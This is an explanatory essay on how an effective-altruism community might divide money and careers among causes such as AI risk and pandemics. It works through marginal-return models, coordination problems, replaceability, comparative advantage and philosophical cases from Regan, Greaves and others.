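# How a community should divide its effort among causes: herding, contrarian entry and division of labour

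## The allocation problem and the ideas needed to follow it

The allocation problem is how people who want to do as much good as possible should divide their money and working time among the world's problems, when each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Economists study the same structure in firms choosing markets, and philosophers of science study it in researchers choosing projects.

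Suppose a biology graduate who can also program wants to spend her career helping to prevent either a loss of human control over advanced AI systems or a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. She reads the arguments and concludes that AI is the larger risk. If nobody else were choosing, that would nearly settle her decision. But several thousand people share her aim, have read the same arguments and are making the same choice in the same few years. If most of them reach her conclusion, AI work will fill up with capable people and she might do more good on pandemics. But if most of them also realise this and switch to pandemics, she would do better to stay with AI.

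### Effective altruism and its funders

Much of the writing on this problem comes from effective altruism. *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction on the movement's online forum, describes it as a project to find the best ways to help others and put them into practice, and reports tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries. The movement's members use the term "cause area" for a broad problem that people can work on or fund, such as global health, farm animal welfare, pandemics or risks from AI.

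The allocation problem is more pressing for members than for most donors because members are unusually willing to move between cause areas. Coefficient Giving (2025) observes that the vast majority of giving goes to areas that donors choose because of personal passion or experience. Someone who gives to a cancer hospital in memory of a parent will keep giving to it whatever other people fund, while a donor who asks where money does the most good will change her answer when other people shift their giving.

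Two organisations, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, handle most of the community's money. Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. GiveWell looks for the health and development programmes that achieve the most per dollar and directs donors to them. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures (GiveWell, 2017) and became independent in June 2017, but it still funds many of the grants that GiveWell recommends. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, reports that the two account for about 80 percent of the money moved by a network of more than 70 organisations. In Moore's figures for 2025, Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion, GiveWell about $490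 million and Founders Pledge, the next largest, about $180 million.

A funder that holds most of the money can more or less set the split, and everyone else reacts to it. That may soon change. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, while the seven founders of Anthropic, an AI company that listed its shares in November 2026, have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many Anthropic employees will also have money to give. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said at a public discussion in July that he did not expect the organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". With more independent donors, more people would have to guess what the others will do. People choosing careers already have to do this,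 since no one assigns careers.

### Marginal returns, diminishing returns and neglectedness

The marginal return of a cause is the good done by the next unit of money or labour, given the money and labour it already receives. It can differ greatly from the average return. A vaccination campaign may have saved thousands of lives, yet another dollar may do little good because the campaign has already reached every village it can.

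Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, illustrates how Open Philanthropy used the idea in its global health work with a hypothetical choice between treating malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and treating childhood cancer in the United States. Malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, while cancers killed roughly 7,420 in all high-income countries. A year's course of preventive malaria drugs costs between $5 and $6.50 per child. So a grantmaker starts with malaria and funds the cheapest ways of saving lives first. As those run out, each further dollar saves fewer lives, until a dollar for malaria saves no more than a dollar for cancer. From then on the grantmaker funds both, with far more going to malaria. Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropy is large enough to reach that point.

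Diminishing returns means that each extra unit tends to do less good than the one before. This is affecting the plans of the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which in November 2026 raised its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, concedes that more funding lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants, but expects there to still be more good opportunities than money to fund them. Reid also gives diminishing returns as a reason to spend soon. Coefficient Giving expects other donors to start funding similar programmes, which will make saving lives more expensive, so it wants to save lives now while it costs less.

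A funder cannot know the whole curve, so it can use a rule that Oehlsen describes: make a grant only if its expected good per dollar exceeds a set minimum, and lower the minimum if too few grants clear it. Applying the same minimum everywhere equalises marginal returns, because the funder moves money out of any area whose next grant falls short. The method needs a common unit, and Oehlsen's covers only health and income. For dangers such as bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving relies more on qualitative comparison and ranking. Nobody has measured the marginal return on AI risk work against that on pandemic work in the way one can compare two malaria programmes.

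When people can't measure directly, they look for signs, and the most common is neglectedness, which means how few resources a cause receives relative to its size. Oehlsen gives the example of lead poisoning. By the estimates Oehlsen uses, lead exposure contributes to about 900,000 deaths a year, more than malaria, yet efforts against it in poorer countries received $10–15 million a year, compared with about $2.5 billion for malaria. Such a gap suggests that cheap opportunities remain, but a problem can also be short of money because nobody knows how to solve it, so funders ask separately whether a cause is tractable.

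A cause also becomes less neglected as donors enter it. In 2024 Coefficient Giving and other donors set up a fund to reduce lead exposure, and Coefficient Giving reports that twelve partners committed over $125 million to it. A donor who chose lead because few others funded it would now have to reassess that choice.

### A model with two causes

A small model makes these ideas exact. A community has 100 units of effort, which can stand for people or for money. It puts *x* units into AI risk and *y* into pandemics, and the good it does is

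3·ln(*x*) + 1·ln(*y*), with *x* + *y* = 100.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time its input doubles. Going from 10 units to 20 in AI risk therefore adds as much good as going from 40 to 80. The 3 and the 1 are weights for how much each cause matters. They were invented to make AI risk three times as important in this example and are not estimates of the causes' real importance.

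The marginal return is the slope of each curve: 3/*x* for AI risk and 1/*y* for pandemics. The numerator stands for importance and the denominator for crowding. If one cause has a higher marginal return, moving a unit to it does more good, so the two returns must be equal at the best split. Setting 3/*x* = 1/*y* gives *x* = 3*y*, and since *x* and *y* add up to 100, *x* = 75 and *y* = 25. Both marginal returns are then 0.04.

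| AI risk / pandemics | Marginal return, AI risk | Marginal return, pandemics | Units that would do as much good if split 75/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 88 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 95 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 100 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 99 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 91 |
| 95 / 5 | 0.032 | 0.200 | 80 |

The best split gives the more important cause more, but not everything. The 3 means only that, at equal spending, a unit in AI risk does three times as much good as a unit in pandemics. With 99 units in AI risk and one in pandemics, the marginal return is about 0.03 in AI risk and 1 in pandemics. Which cause matters most is therefore a different question from where the next unit should go. At 90/10, AI risk still matters more, but the next unit should go to pandemics. The last column shows how much effort each split wastes. A community that misses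 the best split by five units wastes about one percent of its effort, while one that puts 95 units into AI risk wastes a fifth.

The reason to split effort is diminishing returns, not caution. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* argues that a donor who wants the most expected good (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) has no reason to spread money just to be sure of achieving something. Such a donor should fund the best cause until its returns diminish. So although the community as a whole has to be split 75/25, a member with one unit can give all of it to one cause.

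Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* offers a theoretical argument for logarithmic returns. It assumes that a field contains many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others, with about as many problems at each level of difficulty and no link between how hard a problem is and how much good its solution does. If people solve the easy ones first, each new batch takes about ten times as much effort as the one before and does about the same amount of good, so the total good done grows logarithmically with effort. The argument holds for the middle of a field's life, but Cotton-Barratt warns that it can break down near the beginning and the end. For example, when a cause has received no resources, the formula gives the first unit infinite value.

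The best split depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treated returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 modelled GiveWell's returns as diminishing more slowly. Doubling the spending halves the marginal return on a logarithmic curve, while on the GiveWell curve it cuts the marginal return by only about 23 percent. If both causes in the model followed the GiveWell curve, with the weights still at three to one, the best split would be about 95 to 5. So two people who agree on how important the causes are can still disagree about whether the community should concentrate or spread out, because they disagree about how quickly good opportunities run out.

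### Choosing when others are choosing too

The model has a best split, but no one is in charge of reaching it, so each member needs a way to value her own choice. The usual measure is counterfactual impact, which is the value of what happens with her action minus the value of what would have happened without it. Say a charity needs another $10,000 and she gives it. If no one else would have, her impact is whatever the charity does with the money. If another donor would have filled the gap a month later, the charity ends up with much the same budget either way, and her gift has mostly freed that donor to support something else. *Doing good together*, a long guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, builds on this point. It argues that an estimate that holds everyone else fixed can be too high or too low when the community reacts to what its members do.

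This mutual adjustment stops when it reaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can better achieve her own aims by changing only her own choice. Suppose 100 members hold one unit each and all want to make the same total as large as possible. At the best split, 75/25, anyone who switches in either direction makes the total slightly smaller, so this split is also an equilibrium.

People with different aims can get stuck in a much worse outcome. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which 80,000 Hours illustrates with two bank robbers in separate cells. If both keep silent, they go free with half a million dollars each. If only one informs, he keeps the full million and the other serves ten years. If both inform, each serves five years. Each robber does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

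Altruists can differ in their aims, as when one values animals far more than another does, and in their beliefs. Among people who think about AI, the most consequential difference in belief is often about AI timelines, meaning when they expect AI able to transform the world to arrive. Short timelines mean within a few years, and long ones mean decades. Someone who expects such AI in three years has little reason to pay for a six-year doctorate in AI safety, while someone who expects it in thirty may think the doctorate an excellent use of money. People's views on timelines also change. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger admits that people with short timelines had recently made much more accurate predictions than he had, and describes a new team preparing for the possibility that they are right.

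### Five ways of choosing

The biology graduate enters the model when the community is split 60/40. There are five main views on how she should decide.

- **Judge the next career alone.** She takes everyone else's choices as fixed and compares 0.05 with 0.025. AI risk wins unless her training makes her more than twice as productive on pandemics.
- **Treat the community as one portfolio.** She works out that the community should be at 75/25 and asks who can move most cheaply. Perhaps a programmer now working on pandemics should go to AI risk, and she should take the programmer's place. This doesn't require her to think of the community as a kind of super-person. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Doing good together*, argues that altruists need deliberate coordination but can understand it entirely in terms of individual agents.
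- **Fill the gaps others leave.** She looks for whatever her fellow members are overlooking and goes there, even against the prevailing opinion.
- **Share the credit.** She counts as her own only a fair portion of what she and her colleagues achieve together, and picks the work where that portion is largest.
- **Trade.** She finds someone whose timelines differ from hers, and each gives up something that matters less to her in return for something that matters more.

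Which of these serves her best depends partly on facts that the model assumes. In the model she knows the weights are 3 and 1, whereas a real newcomer has to infer them, largely from what other members believe. If a thousand members favour AI risk, she needs to know whether a thousand people weighed the evidence or a few did and the rest copied them. The model also treats members as interchangeable, so it can't show whether a community of people with different opinions and methods finds better answers than a uniform one. Finally, she knows the current split in the model, but real members learn of it late. If all forty people working on pandemics notice at once that AI risk has too few people, all forty may move to it. Historical records, surveys and grant data are needed to find out how often communities overshoot in this way, and how far their spending is from the split their members say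 they want.

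## The view that each person should judge the next dollar or career alone

The simplest of the five views is single-player reasoning, in which the biology graduate takes everyone else's choices as fixed and goes where one more person would add most. Under some conditions, a community whose members all reason this way reaches the best split without anyone planning it. 80,000 Hours uses nearly the same name for this view as a criticism, and it does sound naive, since the whole difficulty is that other people are choosing too.

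### How choices made one at a time reach the best split

In this example, the model's 100 people all accept its weights of 3 for AI risk and 1 for pandemics. They start split 50/50 and reconsider in turn, each seeing the current totals before deciding. The first pandemic worker to reconsider calculates that moving would add 3·ln(51/50), or about 0.059, to the value of AI risk work and subtract ln(50/49), or about 0.020, from the value of pandemic work. The total would rise by 0.039, so she moves. The next one faces a 51/49 split, where the gain from moving is slightly smaller but still positive, and moves too.

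| Moves so far | Split (AI risk / pandemics) | Effect of one more move on the total | Share of the possible gain already achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | +0.039 | 0% |
| 5 | 55 / 45 | +0.032 | 35% |
| 10 | 60 / 40 | +0.024 | 62% |
| 15 | 65 / 35 | +0.017 | 82% |
| 20 | 70 / 30 | +0.009 | 95% |
| 25 | 75 / 25 | −0.001 | 100% |

The 25th mover still adds a little, and then the moves stop because the community has reached its equilibrium. The movers needed to know only the weights, the two current totals and the shape of the returns, not that 75/25 was the target. The early moves achieve most of the gain.

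The argument does not depend on logarithms. *Resource Allocation Based on Past Incident Patterns* (2026) gives the general rule for building an allocation from nothing, which is to hand out one unit at a time, always to the activity where it improves the total most. If no activity has increasing returns, the result is optimal. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) calls this a classical finding and credits it to work from 1966 onwards. If we list what each cause's first unit achieves, then its second, and so on, the values in each list never rise. Someone who takes the best remaining unit 100 times therefore ends up with the 100 best units across all the lists, and no other 100 could achieve more. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017), which is about dividing seats in the US House of Representatives among the states, covers the case of a community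 that starts with the wrong split. Moving one unit at a time can take it from any starting split to the best one without the total ever falling.

Careers fit this less neatly than money does. If nobody can switch and only newcomers choose, a community that starts with 50 people in each cause should send every newcomer to AI risk until the split is 150 to 50, so it has to double in size before it reaches three to one. People also differ in what they can do. If each cause has one vacancy, the first applicant might be able to fill either but take the AI risk post because they are slightly better at it. If the second applicant can do only AI risk, the other post stays empty, even though each person made the best choice available at the time. Patton (2025), in *Online Allocation with Concave, Diminishing-Returns Objectives*, reports that when differing items arrive one by one and have to be placed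 permanently, taking the best immediate option guarantees only half of the best possible total. That is the worst case, and the usual result may be much better, but individual choices no longer guarantee a perfect split.

The method is still attractive because it needs so little organisation. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, describes it as going for the low-hanging fruit, as Oehlsen's grantmaker does by starting with malaria. Donors who do this have no reason to save up for something bigger, and they need to coordinate only to avoid all funding the same opportunity at once.

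### Individual agents and deliberate coordination

A common complaint about effective altruism is that its reasoning leaves out what people achieve together. Hilary Greaves rejects what she calls the collectivist claim, that for some problems an individual makes precisely no difference while a large group makes a great one, so anyone who considers only individual agents will miss the case for acting. But she accepts the coordination claim, that some of the best things a person can do involve making plans with others.

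Her main example is a supermarket that orders 25 more chickens from the slaughterhouse each time it has sold 25. On a given day 578 people buy one. Most of these purchases change nothing, which seems to support the collectivist, but a shopper doesn't know how many others will buy, so she can't tell whether hers is one of them. She has a 24 in 25 chance of causing no deaths and a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25, so on average she causes one, the same as if she had picked out a bird at the farm to be killed. Greaves thinks the same about joining the 1963 March on Washington, where a quarter of a million people demonstrated for civil rights. No marcher knew how large a demonstration had to be to influence politicians, or how many others would come, so each could reasonably think that her presence had some chance of mattering a lot. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) uses "rounding to zero"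 for the mistake of treating a tiny chance as no chance.

Coordination then needs no special kind of agent. One person can organise a march, persuade a colleague or agree with others on who funds what, and she can compare the expected value of each with that of buying malaria nets. This seems right, but while Greaves shows that individuals are the only agents one needs to consider, she doesn't show that an individual should take the choices of others as fixed. Someone who organises a march is counting on other people to change theirs.

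Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, defends the stricter view. Freiman imagines a town building a fence around an enormous lake where hundreds of children are drowning. A volunteer can help build the fence or work as a lifeguard. The fence will have either more than enough builders or too few, whether or not she helps, but as a lifeguard she can save several children. Freiman concludes that she should spend all her time as a lifeguard, even though the fence would save more children than any lifeguard. One objection is that there would be no fence if everybody thought like this. Freiman answers that we would starve if everybody became a neurosurgeon, but no one thinks this is a reason not to become one.

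The neurosurgeon reply is good, since the right choice depends on what others are doing. The lake example is less convincing, because Freiman stipulates that the extra builder makes no difference, and Greaves's point is that people can rarely know this. If the fence would save 500 children and the volunteer has a one in a hundred chance of being the builder who gets it finished, she would save five children in expectation, about as many as a lifeguard would.

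### Projects that yield nothing below a threshold

The table relied on returns that fall smoothly. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluation in aid and development similarly assumes that a small change in funding never produces a huge change in benefits. They argue that this is false in many contexts. Evaluators take what a charity has achieved per dollar, either so far or in the latest period, and predict that the next dollar will do about as well. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism". It works for bednets, because handing out two is much like handing out one twice.

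A farmer wants to clear her field of boulders that take two people to lift. She hires one worker, sees no boulders move, concludes that workers are useless and never hires a second. Côté and Steuwer think that efforts to end oppressive customs are often like this. As long as most families bind their daughters' feet, a family that refuses harms its own daughter's chances of marriage. Once enough families refuse, the pressure disappears and the rest follow. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation. If someone had measured the returns on a campaign against it shortly before it collapsed, they might have found no benefit, or even harm.

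If everyone knows where the threshold is, the method needs only a small change. A water treatment plant cleans no water until someone has paid for the building, but engineers can estimate what the building costs, and after that each day of operation does about the same good. The method is harder to apply when nobody knows where the threshold is, but defenders of marginal thinking can then use the argument about the chickens.

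Suppose a campaign wants a law that would save 4,000 lives, but the law will fail and the money will achieve nothing unless spending reaches some threshold. A donor with $10,000 could instead save two lives by preventing malaria, at Freiman's figure of $5,000 a life. If she thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to $10 million, her gift has a one in 1,000 chance of crossing it. That is an expected four lives saved, so she should back the campaign, although its past returns are zero. If the campaign has already spent $6 million without success, and she still believes that $10 million would be enough, the threshold must lie between $6 million and $10 million. Her chance is then one in 400, or an expected ten lives saved. Past failure has made the next gift look better, whereas the evaluator's method would make it look worse.

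A donor can therefore use expected value to keep the rule of funding whatever does most good at the margin, but must rely on guesses instead of the measurements that made the rule easy to use. The figure of four lives came entirely from the assumption about $10 million. If the threshold might lie anywhere up to $100 million, the gift is worth 0.4 of a life, and giving to malaria charities does far more good. Côté and Steuwer doubt that history can narrow such guesses much, because successful campaigns are few and local conditions differ. They conclude that comparisons between the two kinds of charity are bound to be incomplete and that a donor may reasonably support either.

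The sequential argument also depends on whether donors expect each further effort to be more or less likely than the last to trigger a change. Broi suggests that it might be less likely. Expected returns would then diminish smoothly even though actual returns jump, and donors could go back to funding the best remaining opportunity. In the example just given, expected returns rise instead, so donors acting one at a time may never start on a campaign that they would be right to fund together.

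The rescue also fails when a donor knows that the next threshold is probably far away. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000. For a customer who knows this sales record, the chance that her purchase triggers the extra 5,000 shirts is far below 1 in 5,000, so its expected effect is close to zero. Budolfson argues that the distance from the current total to the next threshold matters most, and he thinks we often know enough about real supply chains to say that this distance is large.

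Hedden replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that this requires detailed knowledge of both the threshold and what others will do. Not even industry experts have that knowledge about chicken farming, but polls provide a good deal of it in elections. Fundraising often looks more like an election, since a campaign may publish its target and the amount raised so far. If a campaign needs $10 million and has raised $200,000, a donor who sees that no one else is interested can be fairly sure that her gift will achieve nothing.

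To judge whether that is a failure of the method, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) proposes comparing the number of contributors a project needs with the number who would be willing to act if they ought to. If there are too few, the group is as powerless as the individual, and she has nothing to regret. The case is more awkward when there are enough donors but each is waiting for the others. Broi gives an example in which two donors choose between an easy project and a systemic one that needs both of them. If both choose the easy project, they achieve 1, because its returns diminish. If they split up, they achieve 0.6, and if both choose the systemic project, they achieve 2.

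If the two donors choose in turn, each adding as much as possible to the current total, the first takes the easy project because the systemic one yields nothing with only one donor. The second does the same, since that brings the total to 1, while choosing the systemic project would leave it at 0.6. They end up with half of what they could have had, and neither can raise the total by switching alone. The first donor's only mistake is to ignore how the other might respond. If she had thought one step ahead, she would have seen that after she chose the systemic project, the other would do best to join her. Even if they choose at the same time, she should pick the systemic project if she thinks the other has more than a 22 percent chance of picking it too.

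Freiman proposes a contract for such cases. Donors pledge, say, $5,000 each, and the money goes to the campaign only if the pledges reach $10 million. Otherwise everyone gets their money back with a $200 bonus. The bonus hardly matters among donors who share the same aims, since it only moves money from one altruist to another, but the refund removes the risk of giving alone. Someone still has to know roughly what the threshold is. The contract fits Greaves's picture well, since an individual can set one up, and doing so is worthwhile because other people will react to it.

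### Where the view holds

Single-player reasoning is therefore safest where returns are smooth, or where uncertainty about a threshold makes expected returns smooth. It also needs current information. If a survey puts the community's split between AI risk and pandemics at 70/30, the graduate will calculate 0.043 for AI risk and 0.033 for pandemics, and choose AI risk. If people have moved since the survey and the split is now 80/20, the true figures are 0.038 and 0.050, and she should have chosen pandemics. Even current totals mislead people when many act on them at the same time.

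The remaining condition is that others do not respond. Budolfson and Spears treat the good done by a donated dollar as the product of three factors: the good done by each unit of the charity's activity, the amount of activity each dollar of its budget pays for, and how much its budget rises when someone gives a dollar. Charity rankings concentrate on the first two. If a large funder tops the charity up to a fixed budget every year, the third factor is zero, and so is the product, however good the charity. This is a problem for the marginal view because meeting its other conditions makes this one harder to meet. Malaria programmes have smooth returns and published data, but those same qualities attract large funders who adjust their grants to what everyone else gives.

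## The view that the community should be treated as one portfolio

When a donor gives to a charity that a large funder tops up, the funder can give the charity less and spend the difference on other grants. Donors call this funging. The gift is then worth whatever those other grants achieve, which may be a great deal. Single-player reasoning leaves out this value because it treats the funder's other grants as fixed. To count it, a donor has to consider where everyone's money goes, and the same is true of people choosing jobs.

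### The person who would have taken the job

In his talk *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, Benjamin Todd (2017), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, describes an argument that many effective altruists had accepted. Amy is considering a job at an effective charity, but if she turns it down, Bob will take it and do it nearly as well. Her impact in the job is therefore close to zero, and she would do better to earn a high salary elsewhere and donate much of it ("earning to give"). Todd apologises for 80,000 Hours' part in spreading this argument.

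One fault is that the charity might hire nobody if Amy says no. Charities in the movement often had posts they had been trying to fill for some time, and donors were ready to pay for any candidate who was good enough. The other fault is that Bob doesn't disappear. If he wants to do good too, he will find something else worth doing. 80,000 Hours puts this into a formula:

Amy's impact is the value of the job, minus the part of that value that would have happened anyway, plus the value of what she frees others to do.

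Suppose the job is worth 10 units, there is an 80 percent chance that Bob would have taken it and done it equally well, and Bob's next-best job is worth 7. The first two terms give 10 − 8 = 2. The last term adds 80 percent of 7, or 5.6, so Amy's impact is 7.6. If Bob would otherwise have gone to a company whose work Amy thinks is worthless, the last term is zero and the single-player answer of 2 is correct.

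Bob's next job may also have had another candidate, who then moves to a third job, and so on. The chain ends when someone takes a job that nobody would otherwise have filled. So even if Amy is completely replaceable, she adds one person to the community's least valuable filled job. Todd had seen the opposite mistake do damage when someone declined a job because others could do it, and an organisation then had to move someone from an equally important job to fill it.

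### From the best allocation to one person's choice

80,000 Hours instead recommends the portfolio approach, a name it credits to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. A member lists all the opportunities that clear a common bar, works out the ideal spread of the community's people across them, and then does whatever most helps the community move towards that allocation over the next few years. Unlike single-player reasoning, this approach allows for other members moving too, so members can find swaps.

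In one of the guide's examples, a programmer is choosing between software engineering, which would let her donate, and an operations job, keeping a nonprofit running. She is good at engineering and average at operations, so considering only her own options, she should probably choose software. But another member is choosing between the same operations job and a career in finance, where he could donate more than she could. Say she could give $50,000 a year and he could give $150,000. The nonprofit fills the job either way, but the community gets $150,000 a year in donations if she takes it and only $50,000 if he does. She should take it unless he is so much better at operations that the difference is worth more than $100,000 a year.

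The programmer has a comparative advantage in operations, meaning that she gives up the least output elsewhere by doing it. She need not be the better operations manager. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* shows when this matters, using an example of two people who can each do research or outreach. The numbers are units of impact.

| | Research | Outreach |
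|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If there is plenty of room in both kinds of work, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, for a total of 11 units, and neither needs to consider what the other does. Now suppose each kind of work has room for only one person. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research they achieve 8 units, and if they swap they achieve 6. Dave should therefore do research, although Carlie is better at it and he is better at outreach than at research, because he gives up three units by leaving outreach and Carlie would give up five.

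Comparative advantage also matters when different kinds of work depend on each other, as nonprofit work and donating do. The same article gives an example with 30 stronger and 30 weaker candidates. Each stronger candidate can either produce 3 units at a nonprofit or donate $4, and each weaker candidate can either produce 1 unit or donate $2. Each nonprofit worker costs $2. Although the stronger candidates can donate twice as much, the best arrangement is for all 30 of them to work at nonprofits, funded by the weaker candidates' donations, which produces 90 units. If 20 of the stronger candidates donated instead, their $80 would fund the other 40 people to work at nonprofits, but this would produce only 60 units.

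The same reasoning can lead someone to work on a cause she ranks second. A person with a medical background who thinks AI risk is more pressing than pandemics might, if she were acting alone, retrain in machine learning or earn to give. But the community needs people who understand biology, and 80,000 Hours argues that someone with medical training is plausibly among the best placed to do that work. It gives the example of Greg Lewis, a doctor who wrote the organisation's guide to catastrophic biological risks. Todd reports that Lewis had calculated how many lives a doctor saves, concluded that he could do more good outside the clinic, and took a master's degree in public health, even though he thought AI risk might be the higher priority.

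### A rough split among causes

The number of people who should follow Lewis depends on the ideal allocation of the community's resources, and 80,000 Hours offers a rough guess at one. It would put 40 percent into the most effective area, 23 percent into the next one or two, 12 percent into research on which problems matter most, 15 percent into a range of neglected areas that might become top priorities later, and 10 percent into areas with a high probability of success.

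The split assumes that everyone agrees about priorities. The community still has reasons to spread out, including diminishing returns and the value of exploring unfamiliar areas. The guide adds that expertise and contacts take years to build, so a community that may need them in some area later should start now. Visible successes in global health and farm animal welfare also improve the movement's reputation, including with people who care little about its other work.

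80,000 Hours reached these numbers by judgement, and warns that they could easily change "by 10 points or more". A change of 10 points would put the top area between 30 and 50 percent, and the areas with a high probability of success between 0 and 20. The split also assumes that all areas can absorb similar amounts. In practice, returns probably diminish much faster in AI safety than in global health, so the community could end up spending most of its resources on global health even if AI safety started out much more effective, although 80,000 Hours did not expect this. A member can use such a split to notice that an area has almost nobody in it, but it is too rough to help much in choosing between an area at 20 percent and one at 25.

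### How far other people respond

All the swaps so far require someone else to move. If Dave is going to do outreach whatever happens, Carlie would add nothing there and should do research, where she adds 2. This single-player answer is right because Dave does not respond to her choice. 80,000 Hours describes a range from this case to a fully responsive community, in which everyone will switch to any job above the bar, and real communities lie somewhere between the two.

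In the model with two causes, the biology graduate arrives when the community is split 60/40 between AI risk and pandemics, while the best split is 75/25. The other members are assumed to be equally productive in both causes. The table shows how much more productive she must be on pandemics than on AI risk to justify choosing pandemics, depending on how many pandemic workers are willing to move.

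| Pandemic workers willing to move | Split after they move | Productivity she needs on pandemics, relative to AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 40 | more than 2.0 times |
| 5 | 65 / 35 | more than 1.6 times |
| 10 | 70 / 30 | more than 1.3 times |
| 15 or more | 75 / 25 | more than 1.0 times |

If nobody else moves, the single-player answer is still correct. If enough people move, the community reaches the best split whichever cause the graduate joins, so she should choose the one where she is more productive, even if the difference is small. If she is 50 percent more productive on pandemics, she should choose AI risk in a community where five people would move and pandemics in one where ten would. Once the community has reached a 75/25 split, single-player reasoning gives the same answer as the portfolio approach because the marginal returns are equal.

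According to 80,000 Hours, a community's responsiveness depends on how well news of its needs spreads, how willing members are to act on that news, and how much they agree about what is best. 80,000 Hours considers effective altruism at least somewhat responsive, though often slow. A graduate choosing a career can more easily wait for news to spread than a charity that needs an accountant next month.

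Responsive donors can also delay each other's giving. If several of them like the same charity, each has a reason to wait, since another may fill the funding gap and she can still fill it later if no one does. The charity's leaders then spend their time fundraising. 80,000 Hours suggests that interested donors each cover a share of the gap in proportion to their annual giving. Alternatively, a donor who finds something clearly above the bar for funding can immediately fund up to half the gap, without comparing it with every other opportunity.

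### Two people who do their best and miss the best outcome

These are practical reasons for thinking about the whole community. There is also a philosophical argument that individual reasoning can be faultless and still fall short. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. Neither can influence the other. The value of the outcome depends on who pushes:

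| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Unlike the bank robbers in the prisoner's dilemma, Whiff and Poof want the same thing. If both push, each has done the best possible act given what the other did. The same is true if neither pushes, because if only one had pushed, the value would have fallen from 6 to 0. Both would then have obeyed the instruction to produce the best consequences they could, but the outcome would be four units worse than if both had pushed.

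Regan thinks the instruction is compatible with the best outcome. Whenever a group produces the best outcome it can, each member must have done the best individual act, since otherwise she could have improved the outcome by changing her act alone. But every member can do the best individual act without the group achieving its best outcome.

It may seem obvious that both should push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two rational and well-meaning people who know this about each other will choose the actions that lead to the best result. Regan agrees that they should push, but denies that the instruction requires it. If Poof does not push, for whatever reason, the instruction requires Whiff not to push either. By expected value, Whiff should push only if the chance that Poof will push is above 37.5 percent. So if each has good reason to expect the other not to push, both can be right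 not to push, even though the result is worse than if both had pushed.

A variant of the case is more like the choice between causes. The outcome is worth 4 if only one person pushes, 3 if both do, and 0 if neither does. The best outcome now requires two people in identical positions to act differently. A rule like "do what would be best if everyone in your position did it" would have both push, producing 3 instead of 4. Similarly, a community of identical members can't reach a 75/25 split if they all follow the same argument to the same cause.

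Regan proposes that each person first identify who else is willing and able to co-operate, and then do her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. This suits a partly responsive community. If only five pandemic workers would move, the graduate should plan for 65/35 with those five and treat everyone else's choices as fixed. Identifying them may be hard, because one person's willingness can depend on another's, and Regan devotes much of the book to showing that the procedure is not circular.

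In *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, Dietz (2019) applies the case to the movement. Dietz's two donors, like Broi's, choose between a safe option and a reform that needs them both. Each gift to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, lifts one person out of poverty. Two gifts to a campaign to remove restrictions on immigration lift millions, but one gift achieves nothing. If both donors choose GiveDirectly, neither has done wrong by the standards of effective altruism. Dietz concludes that the movement's philosophy is incomplete rather than mistaken, and that its members should recognise that they also have an obligation as a group to do the most good they can.

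Dietz is responding to the philosopher Brian Berkey, who posed a dilemma for critics who want effective altruists to work for institutional reform. Effective altruism can already recommend a member's efforts if they would help bring about a reform, and if they would achieve nothing, she should help people in some other way. Dietz accepts this as an account of what each individual should do, but that leaves it unclear what difference the group's obligation makes. His answer is team reasoning, in which a donor asks what the group should do and then does her part, provided she expects others to do theirs.

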